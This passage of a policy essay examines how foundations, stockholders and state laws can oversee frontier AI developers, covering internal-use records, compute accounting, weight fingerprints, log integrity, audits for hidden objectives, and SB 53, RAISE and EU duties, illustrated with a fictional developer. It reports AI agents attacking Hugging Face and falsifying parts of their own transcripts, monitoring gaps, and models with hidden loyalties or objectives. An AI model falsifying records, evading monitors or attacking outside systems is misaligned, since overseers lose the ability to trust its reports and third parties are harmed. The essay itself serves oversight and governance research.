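OpenAI's statements that summer were more reassuring. It said the safety committee would oversee the investigation of the incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and security and said these safeguards were guiding the pace of development. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also disputes a report that it disbanded its preparedness team in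 July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The Preparedness Framework covers internal deployment. But in May, to comply with California and EU rules, OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework that applies largely to models it deploys externally. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the narrower framework, so the promises about internal use have less legal force.

### Who has joined the boards

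In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments with a possible stock-market listing in 2027. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain counted six of ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

Paul Christiano's appointment on September 9 bears more directly on oversight. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation put him on its own board and the safety committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. This gave the foundation its second director outside the company's board about six weeks before the deadline. California's text had asked for a "current" director, and Christiano was not one when OpenAI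 signed it, but Delaware simply asked for two directors outside the company's board. Even the highly critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also urged the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. His expertise should make it harder to mislead the committee about a model. But he and Kolter are two of the foundation board's eleven directors, and would need four more to win a vote of the full board.

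Contracts with companies in which OpenAI's leaders hold stakes would test that board's independence. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. It says that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold personal stakes in Cerebras. Those stakes do not prove misconduct, and directors without one may have approved the deal. OpenAI promised California a robust conflict-of-interest policy but has not published the details, so outsiders cannot check whether it followed the policy.

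### How long the bargaining power lasts

The OpenAI case shows that a veto holder can trade its consent for oversight. How much oversight it can get depends on what the company would do without that consent. Suppose a financing that needs the foundation's consent is worth $1 billion more to Halden than the best alternative that doesn't. Halden should then be willing to accept oversight that costs it up to $1 billion. If Halden later earns enough to pay for its own data centres, the financing might be worth only $50 million more than doing without, and the foundation could get very little oversight in return for its consent.

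The holder's power also falls as soon as it consents. Suppose Halden agreed to inspections that cost it $100 million a year, and later considers obstructing them. If the chance of being caught is 10 percent and the penalty is $500 million, the expected cost of cheating is $50 million, half the cost of the inspections. The penalty would have to exceed $1 billion, or the chance of discovery 20 percent, before complying was cheaper. Concern for its reputation and employees' consciences would also discourage cheating, but the holder should not give its consent in exchange for a duty it cannot check.

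In March 2026, only five months after the attorneys general agreed not to object to its restructuring, OpenAI raised $122 billion. OpenAI does not have to notify them of ordinary fundraising, so they had no new consent to offer in exchange for further commitments.

Negotiated conditions have another weakness when the danger comes from the company's own leaders, who negotiate for it and may be happier to spend its money on reports and committees than to accept limits on their own access to models. OpenAI's conditions contain nothing specific about executives' use of internal models. The attorneys general may not have asked for such terms, since their legal concern was the charity and its mission.

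The attorneys general would regain bargaining power if OpenAI pursued a sale or a financing that required a new class of stock with votes on directors. They might also regain it if OpenAI went public. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). If the listing changes the Class N rights, the foundation must approve it and the attorneys general must get 21 days' notice. If OpenAI can list without changing those rights, it may not need a new agreement with either attorney general. The foundation, as a large stockholder, would also gain from a successful listing and may not want to hold it up.

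Public authorities have other sources of pressure. Days after OpenAI filed for an IPO, 42 state attorneys general were investigating it over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). A settlement could impose new duties even if OpenAI took no corporate action that required consent. Embarrassment can also push a company to change. In November 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began letting Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). But OpenAI describes this as a pilot, and a company can end a voluntary pilot more easily than an agreement with a state.

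A veto holder that expects its power to fade can give consent in stages. For example, the foundation could approve a new class of stock but let Halden sell a third of it each year, provided an outside inspector first confirms that the company has kept its promises. Investors would charge more for funding that might stop, and a company with other options might refuse the deal. A less expensive option is an automatic consequence, such as suspending executives' access to unrestricted models whenever an inspection report is more than 30 days late. OpenAI's memorandum has neither arrangement. If OpenAI's listing does need consent, its foundation and the attorneys general could ask for one then, along with full-time staff for the safety committee and a definition of "safety and security" that expressly covers executives' use of internal models.

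## What an overseer would have to see inside the developer

An overseer with the right to inspect a developer still has to choose which records to examine, because a company with tens of thousands of AI agents produces far more than anyone could read, and nearly all of them concern ordinary work. To find misuse by leaders, the overseer needs a few records that leaders would struggle to stay out of. Using, altering or hiding a model would normally leave an entry in at least one of them.

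Outsiders have already seen some of this material. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the group studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and unpublished information about how the companies used them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends going further and giving outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. The evaluators would check how a developer monitors its AI agents, what it permits the agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

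They are mainly concerned with AI agents that disobey instructions. An executive who misuses an agent wants it to obey, so a monitor built to catch disobedient agents may raise no alarm. But much of the evidence is the same in both cases. For example, a list of who approved each change in an agent's permissions also shows which executives requested a change.

### Six records and the misuse each would reveal

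| Record | What it contains | Misuse it would best reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | Every trained model and modified version, with the dates of its first use inside and outside the company | Secret internal deployment; capability hoarding |
| Access register | Who can use each model, who approved this, and when it changed | A leader's private access to an unrestricted model |
| Log of privileged use | Every session with an unrestricted or unreleased model, including instructions and replies | Private use of the best models |
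| Compute account | The chip-hours available and the work that used them | Unlisted training; large amounts of diverted AI labour |
| Weight fingerprints | A short code calculated from each model's weights | Tampering with a model after its tests |
| Change history | Each change to training data, training code and standing instructions, with its author and approver | Attempts to train in a secret loyalty; altered instructions |

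The model inventory has to begin well before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Starting the inventory when a safety audit is complete would also be too late. Under a goal that Anthropic retired in October 2026, the officer in charge of its safety policy could allow temporary internal use before the audit was finished, and usually would (Anthropic's *Previous goals*). *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, observes that risks now emerge during development. The safest starting point is therefore the day training begins.

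The inventory also has to include modified versions. Researchers often fine-tune models, training them a little further on a small set of examples. Davidson and colleagues point out that any fine-tuning could produce a version that doesn't follow the original rules. A large developer may create thousands of these versions, so software would have to add each one to the inventory when someone saves it.

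With an inventory, Halden's foundation could have compared two dates and seen the release lag grow from three months to six. It could also have asked in April why the model had missed its planned release, instead of learning about the delay when the product appeared.

The access register would have helped even earlier. When two Halden engineers set up an unrestricted model for the chief executive in February, the register would have recorded the new account, its owner and the people who approved it. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on what each person needs for their work. An overseer could then concentrate on the exceptions, such as a chief executive with the permissions of a security researcher. The register shows only who could have used a model, so the overseer also needs the log to find out who did and for what.

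### Accounting for computing power

A leader can leave a model off the inventory, but the model still needs chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting for countries that want to check each other's data centres. An inspector adds up the declared and verified work, subtracts it from the developer's total computing capacity, and sees whether enough is left for a hidden training run.

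Suppose Halden has 100,000 chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month of 720 hours. Halden's records account for 66 million of these. The remaining 6 million is what about 8,300 chips would supply by running all month.

The gap may have an innocent explanation, since chips break down, wait for data and stand idle between jobs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that could confirm which chips were idle. Electricity readings would also help, because an idle chip uses much less power than a busy one.

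Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* gives the example of a company that declares a training run as 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If an inspector had used the declared figure to allow 12 million chip-hours for such a run at Halden, the chips would have needed about 18 million, which alone would explain the gap.

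Halden could also hide a gap by exaggerating its declared work. If it claimed that serving customers took 6 million more chip-hours than it did, the account would balance. The inspector therefore has to verify some of the declared jobs, for example by running parts of them again and measuring how long they take. The inspector should get the number of chips from suppliers' invoices and cloud providers' bills, since Halden could leave rented chips out of its own list.

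According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the declared uses of computing power should ideally add up to the total used. Small percentage errors matter because the total is large. At Halden, a 1 percent error is 720,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips running all month. Under the assumptions behind Davidson and colleagues' estimate for 2030, 1,000 chips could do the work of between 10 and 100,000 people.

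An executive's private conversations with a model would never show up in this account. Even eight chips running all month use only 5,760 chip-hours, less than 0.01% of Halden's total. Compute accounting is useful mainly for finding a secret training run or a large hidden team of agents. Charnock and colleagues note that METR found developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal computing use, so some would have to improve their bookkeeping first.

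### How much misuse a log review would catch

Suppose the log contains *k* sessions in which a leader misused a model. Reviewers read a random share *f* of all sessions and recognise misuse in a session they read with probability *r*. Each of the *k* sessions therefore exposes the leader with probability *fr*, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *fr*)^*k*.

The table assumes that reviewers recognise misuse half the time.

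| Misuse sessions in the log | Share of sessions read | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 percent | 39 percent |
| 10 | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 | 4 percent | 18 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 | 100 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 0 | 100 percent | 0 |

A leader who holds 50 such sessions and keeps 40 of them out of the log reduces the chance of discovery from 39 to 10 percent. Reviewers would have to read about five times as many sessions to make up for this. If the leader keeps all 50 out, reading more of the log won't help. A complete log therefore matters at least as much as the effort put into reviewing it.

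Accidental gaps do much less harm than deliberate ones. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the records of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. They estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, partly because some of the computing environments had restarted. If a log randomly lost 10 percent of its sessions, about 45 of the leader's 50 sessions would remain, and the chance of discovery would fall only from 39 to 36 percent. But in about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had falsified part of the record of what they did.

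A high rate of coverage can also be misleading. Charnock and colleagues write that OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of internal traffic, yet the Hugging Face attack fell within a gap in that monitoring. If a company runs 10 million sessions a month, 0.1 percent is 10,000 sessions, far more than one executive would need to misuse the models. An overseer should ask which sessions the monitoring leaves out and who decided to exclude them.

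The best way to improve the odds of catching misuse is to keep a separate log of privileged use and read all of it. Suppose Halden's ten most senior people hold a total of 400 sessions a month with unrestricted models. If each session takes fifteen minutes to review, one person could read them all in 100 hours. If ten of those sessions involved misuse, even a reviewer who recognises it only half the time would almost certainly catch at least one.

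That near-certainty depends on each session giving the reviewer an independent chance of recognising misuse. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely kinds of misuse, and reviewers always recognise one and never the other. They would still recognise half of all misuse on average, but the chance of catching a leader who sticks to one kind could never exceed 50 percent, however many sessions they read. Someone who knows the relevant business, such as a former lobbyist or securities trader, might recognise misuse that an engineer would miss.

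AI could read far more than people can. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of keeping comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development by January 1, 2027, and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. No other developer's published plan comes as close to the records in the table. Whether this would restrain Anthropic's own leaders depends on who can edit the records and who receives the findings. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, so overseers also can't rely on an agent's written reasoning to reveal what a log leaves out.

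### Fingerprints and the history of changes

A standard calculation called a hash turns all of a model's weights into a short code. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same weights gets the same code, but if even one weight has changed, the code will be completely different. Davidson and colleagues suggest computing the code immediately after training, saving it in several safe places and checking regularly that the model's weights still produce it.

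Suppose an outside auditor tests Halden's new model in August and keeps a fingerprint of its weights. In September someone trains the model further to favour the chief executive. When the auditor recalculates the fingerprint in October, it no longer matches, and Halden has to explain why. The auditor does not need to keep a copy of the weights, which makes this check easier for a company to accept than most.

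A fingerprint can show only changes made after it was recorded. If a leader had the loyalty trained into the model before August, every later check would still match. A match also doesn't prove that customers are using the tested model, because the company could keep that model on one server and run a different one on the rest.

Anthropic has built a prototype that addresses this second problem by checking whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal traffic between models and users to detect alterations, and this has already caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic says it wants to stop sophisticated attackers from modifying its models after training. The same check would catch an executive who swapped a model, if someone outside the executive's control received the results.

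An overseer needs the change history to investigate what happened before the fingerprint. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving auditors the training data, the code that generated it, the training code and the detailed edit history of that code. They suspect that a sophisticated secret loyalty would require very specific techniques, which would be much easier to spot in the code than in the finished model. They also suggest logging what researchers do on their own machines and the reasoning of AI systems that help build models. At Halden, such logs would probably have captured the chief executive's order to the AI agents.

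The change history should also cover the model's standing instructions, such as its system prompt. Users noticed the changes to Grok's prompt because they were crude. A record of every change, and of whether a second person had approved it, would reveal a subtler edit just as quickly.

Anthropic's experience suggests that checking samples of training data may add little to a company's existing reviews. Anthropic used to routinely check a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training against its published principles for its Claude models. It stopped the routine checks because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a later repeat also found nothing. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but a sample can easily miss a small, deliberate change. A complete history of who changed what would be more helpful for catching such changes.

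### Searching a model for a hidden objective

An auditor can also examine the model itself. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested how well this works with an auditing game in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model, as a customer would, did not. This account comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), which also reports larger experiments to find out which resources an auditor needs.

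In one experiment on a developer that deceives its auditor, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The auditor, itself a small neural network, received a question and the answer that one of these classifiers had supposedly given. It had to tell whether the answer was genuine or was the classifier's answer to a different question.

Goyal and colleagues varied how many questions the auditor could send, how large a network it could use, and how much access it had to the classifier's internals. With the least access, the auditor received only the classifier's answer. Higher levels added the raw score behind the answer, then the internal layers one at a time. Internal access mattered most for detecting false answers, and the layers closest to the question helped more than those closest to the answer.

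They also tested lie detection on four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Seeing one internal layer helped the auditor a lot, but seeing more layers added little. On kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on, more access did not always help, although a larger network did. When the task was to measure whether a classifier treated two groups differently, the number of questions and the size of the network mattered more than internal access.

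These results suggest that Halden's foundation should have its auditor question the model directly, instead of accepting a folder of test results or answers passed on by Halden's staff. The auditor should use a copy whose fingerprint it has checked, and should be able to inspect the model's internal layers. If Halden refuses this much access, the foundation could ask to put more questions to the model and to use more computing power, but these are a poor substitute when the developer may be lying.

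The experiments were easier than a real audit because each auditor learned from thousands of examples that the researchers had already labelled as honest or false. Nobody has such a collection of real executives' secret loyalties, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* warns that current audits can miss them. A clean audit should therefore make an overseer somewhat less worried, but it is no reason to stop collecting the change history.

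### Keeping the records out of executives' control

Davidson and colleagues want a developer's security to hold even against its most senior executives. Ordinary security is designed to protect a company's systems from outsiders and junior staff, and it usually leaves someone at the top with the authority to make exceptions. If the engineers who run Halden's log report to the chief executive, the chief executive can order them to switch it off, as happened in February.

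A log can survive an order to delete or rewrite entries if no single person inside the company can change it. Software can number each entry and add a fingerprint of the entry before it. Anyone who later deletes or rewrites an entry breaks the chain, and an overseer who holds a recent fingerprint can detect the break. The fingerprints have to leave the company as staff create the entries, because an executive who controls the only copy could rebuild the whole chain.

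This protects existing log entries but does nothing about sessions that never reach the log. To detect those, the overseer needs a second count of requests from a different source. Suppose the servers that run Halden's unrestricted model count 1,040 requests in a week and the log contains 1,000. The overseer then knows that 40 requests are missing and can ask who had access at the time, even without knowing what the requests were about. To hide them, a leader would also have to falsify the server count, which would probably take another team's help. Any change to the logging should also send the overseer an automatic notice.

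Executives have some reasonable objections. Halden's chief executive said that the log would expose conversations with lawyers, which the law usually keeps confidential. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that courts can demand logs as evidence. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A complete record of how a developer builds its models would also be valuable to competitors and foreign spies.

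One compromise is to keep the full log on the company's premises and send only the fingerprints outside. The log would be encrypted so that neither the company nor the overseer could open it alone. The overseer would routinely see the time of each session, the account, the model and the amount of computing used. To read a session marked as legal advice, it would need the agreement of an independent lawyer. The chief executive could still hide misuse by marking sessions as legal advice, but forty hours a week of such sessions with an unrestricted model would attract attention.

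The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can limit an investigation when it sets the terms after an incident. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, according to Goyal and colleagues. They did get a fuller set of transcripts when they asked for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. If the company's leaders were the suspects, they would be setting the terms of an investigation into themselves.

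The volume of records was also a difficulty. The investigators had to get through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a small foundation might not be able to pay for several such reviews a year. An overseer with permanent access to a short list of records could at least learn the company's systems before an emergency.

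### What a stockholder can demand to see today

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives every stockholder a right to inspect some of a company's records. A foundation or government with a golden share could use this right. An attorney general could not, because the office holds no shares. But the office has its own powers to investigate charities.

Until March 2025, Delaware stockholders had a broader right to inspect company records. Courts let them read emails between the relevant people if the formal board papers did not answer a legitimate question (law-firm article on Mondaq, 2025). Some judges ordered inspections almost as extensive as the exchange of evidence in a full lawsuit (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, 2025). Delaware narrowed the right after companies complained about the burden.

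The law now lists the records that count as "books and records". They include the charter, the minutes of board and stockholder meetings, the materials directors received for their decisions, annual financial statements, and directors' and officers' independence questionnaires. A court generally can't order a company to produce anything else, but the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes two exceptions. If a company lacks certain records on the list, such as board minutes, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent. The court can also order the company to produce other records if the stockholder has a compelling need for them.

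Suppose Halden's foundation suspects in June that the chief executive is misusing a model. It sends the company a written demand that states a proper purpose, describes with reasonable precision the records it wants and explains how they relate to that purpose. To investigate wrongdoing, it also needs some credible evidence that wrongdoing may have occurred. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the foundation can go to court, as Fletcher had to do with ION.

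If the foundation wins, it receives the board's minutes and papers. These would show whether the directors had approved an unrestricted model for the chief executive or heard about the release delays. The questionnaires might reveal a stake in another company. But the papers on the list contain nothing about the private sessions, because the chief executive never told the board about them. The access register, the session log and the compute account are on the list only if someone gave them to the directors.

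The foundation could try the exception for compelling need. It would have to meet all the ordinary conditions and also show, by clear and convincing evidence, that specific records are necessary and essential to its purpose, according to another article on Mondaq. That is hard for an outsider who may not know that a particular log exists. The February messages between the chief executive and the two engineers would be excellent evidence. Before 2025 the foundation might have obtained them under the old rule on emails, but now it would probably need the exception.

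Companies that keep thorough board records can also benefit most from the new law's protections, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, because stockholders then have less reason to ask for anything more. A developer could keep excellent minutes and still give its executives unrecorded access to every model. Later court decisions have confirmed that section 220 remains useful to stockholders, but its main use is to investigate what a board did. It also provides copies of past documents, whereas monitoring requires new information every week or month.

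Directors have much wider access to company records than stockholders do, for purposes related to their role, which is another reason a right to appoint a director can be more useful than a veto. A stockholder can also negotiate for more access than the law provides. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's foundation have broad contractual or charter rights to information, and section 220 does not prevent a golden share from carrying a right to all six records. Some laws require developers to disclose certain information to the authorities, whether or not a stockholder asks for it.

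### What the records cannot show

Even perfect records would cover only what happens on the developer's systems. A chief executive could act on a model's advice in a private meeting, use another company's model, or ask a friend with access to do the work. An overseer therefore has to connect the records with outside events, such as a share trade.

Purpose is the hardest thing to establish. Davidson and colleagues point out that some misuse closely resembles legal activity such as lobbying, and that repairing software and attacking it both start with looking for weaknesses. Suppose Halden's chief executive asks a model which members of a committee are undecided about a safety rule and what matters to each of them. A public-affairs manager might ask the same question as part of ordinary work. The log would contain the same words in both cases, and neither session would be improper by itself.

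Release delays are similarly ambiguous. An overseer can check whether Halden did security testing during the three extra months, but even if the testing was real, the delay may also have had a private motive.

Davidson and colleagues recommend reviewing patterns across many sessions, alongside each user's role and duties. One question about a committee is unremarkable, but thirty sessions on its members' debts, marriages and medical histories would be hard to explain as lobbying. A chief executive, however, has such a broad role that they can find a business reason for almost any single request.

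A developer could require everyone to state a reason before opening an unrestricted model, and keep that statement with the session. This would take honest users perhaps a minute each time, but a dishonest user would have to write down a lie in advance, without knowing which sessions a reviewer would read or what other evidence might turn up later. The overseer could then compare the stated reason with what the leader asked the model to do, though it still could not see the leader's motive.

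## Duties that apply without a transaction

An overseer can examine a developer's records only if the developer keeps them and has to hand them over. An affirmative mandate can require both, even in a year without a transaction. But leaders can avoid a badly chosen trigger in a mandate as easily as one in a veto.

### When a duty falls due

The table applies five kinds of trigger to Halden, the fictional developer whose chief executive began misusing a new model in February and released its public version in July.

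| Trigger | Example of a duty | When it would first apply at Halden | How leaders could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Publish test results before launch | July | Keep the model inside |
| Training above a threshold | Notify an agency once training passes a set number of operations | Before January | Stay just under the number, or understate the computing used |
| Internal use | Test the model before staff use it | January | Describe the use as research |
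| Serious incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | When someone discovers the misuse, if the definition covers it | Avoid looking |
| Calendar date | Report on internal use every quarter | End of March | File a vague report |

A fixed training threshold weakens over time. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps falling threefold a year, in two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only about 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below a threshold of 10²⁶.

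Leaders cannot postpone a report that is due on a fixed date, but Halden's report in March would have helped only if the form had included a question about who was using unrestricted models. The best arrangement is probably a duty to report when staff first use a model and every quarter after that.

### Why a duty tied to release comes too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues against relying on release as the trigger for safety duties. Many developers' safety policies then centred on testing a model before public release, much as carmakers crash-test a car. This suits a product that mainly endangers its users, but a powerful model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company, because a thief can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or the model can pursue goals nobody intended. If staff start using a model before it is tested,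 the tests do nothing to prevent internal misuse.

METR still considers pre-release testing necessary. It also wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecast what their next models will be able to do, monitor how staff use the models, and protect whistleblowers better. It points out that researchers who study dangerous pathogens have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

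A release rule therefore misses internal misuse for much the same reason a veto does. Leaders can misuse a model before the company takes the step that triggers the rule. At Halden, the rule would not have applied until five months after the chief executive got an unrestricted model, and the testers would probably have examined the public version instead. Each new release duty also gives a company slightly more reason to keep its best model internal.

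### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, combined with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties: publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new model available to others, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents to that office.

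The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the release report does not cover a model that stays inside the company. The other duties do cover internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders. The developer must follow this framework but chooses most of the contents. As described earlier, OpenAI published a narrower framework for legal purposes that applies largely to external deployment.

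Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer may set a different reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. This is the closest the state comes to a duty with fixed deadlines for internal models.

The summaries are confidential, and within the office only people with a specific need may read them. A foundation with a golden share would have no right to a copy under this law. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the office must publish an anonymised report on critical safety incidents every year from January 2027, but that report does not cover ordinary internal use.

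The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most misuse by a developer's leaders. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping control, or by committing a cyberattack or certain crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

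Halden's chief executive, who used a model to lobby and trade shares, would fall far below this threshold. Even an executive who used a model to cause $2 billion of damage to a competitor's systems might fall outside the definition, because the executive supervised the attack.

The incident rules are similarly narrow. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Two of the four kinds of incident require a death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face could have fallen only under the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

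SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This could matter if leaders lied about what an internal model could do. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify (2026)*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check those disclosures. The report also concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

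### The first allegation under SB 53

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

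OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it called the framework's wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

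Nolan reported that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation had led to no known penalty by then. The dispute illustrates a weakness of rules that a company writes for itself, because the company can interpret unclear passages in its own favour. The Midas Project could at least compare a public framework with a public report on the model. Outsiders would have had no such report for a model that OpenAI used only internally.

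### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power may matter for internal use, because the office could ask for more detail without waiting for the legislature.

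New York's duties currently follow California's closely. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that large developers must send the regulator summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the regulator accepts. This differs slightly from California, where the developer can set the schedule itself. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. New York's law therefore has the same gap for an executive who supervises the harm. An incident report must indicate whether internal use was involved.

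According to Davis Polk, developers must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, and New York's attorney general can enforce some of the duties. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but names the Department of Financial Services as the body that imposes them. A developer can also meet New York's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state accepts as equally strict.

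### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act is stricter in some ways, but it focuses on products on the European market. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then protect the model against theft, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development.

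The main duties fall on a company that places a model on the EU market. Under recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, these duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Searching a legislator's medical history affects the legislator's rights, so Halden could not rely on that exemption. But if the model never reached the EU market, the Commission might have no power over it, and probably would not learn of the search anyway.

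The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at points they choose, such as when more people get access. They must also protect unreleased weights from insiders. They send most of the information to the AI Office in a report due by the time the model reaches the market, with updates at least every six months for their most capable models. They must submit a first report on any serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

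According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the EU requires companies to give regulators some of the information that California makes companies publish. Regulators can receive more sensitive details this way, but outsiders cannot check how regulators use them.

| Law | Who learns about internal use | What protects whistleblowers | Highest penalty |
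|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Its own rules, mainly for safety staff | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's Department of Financial Services | The state's general labour law | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, mainly for models sold in the EU | The EU's whistleblower directive | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

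For a developer with $10 billion in yearly sales, a $1 million fine in California would be 0.01 percent of sales, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. If its leaders thought they had a 10 percent chance of being caught, the expected cost of one violation in California would be $100,000. Publicity and the risk of losing staff would probably worry them more than the fine.

### Whether an engineer could report the chief executive

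Two Halden engineers knew in February that the chief executive wanted an unrestricted model without logging. SB 53 bars a developer from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from warning the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can investigate. A large developer must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Officers and directors receive these reports at least quarterly, but an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it, which makes the channel much more useful against leaders.

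SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include an engineer who sets up accounts. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. The chief executive's lobbying is neither a violation of SB 53 nor a danger of that kind.

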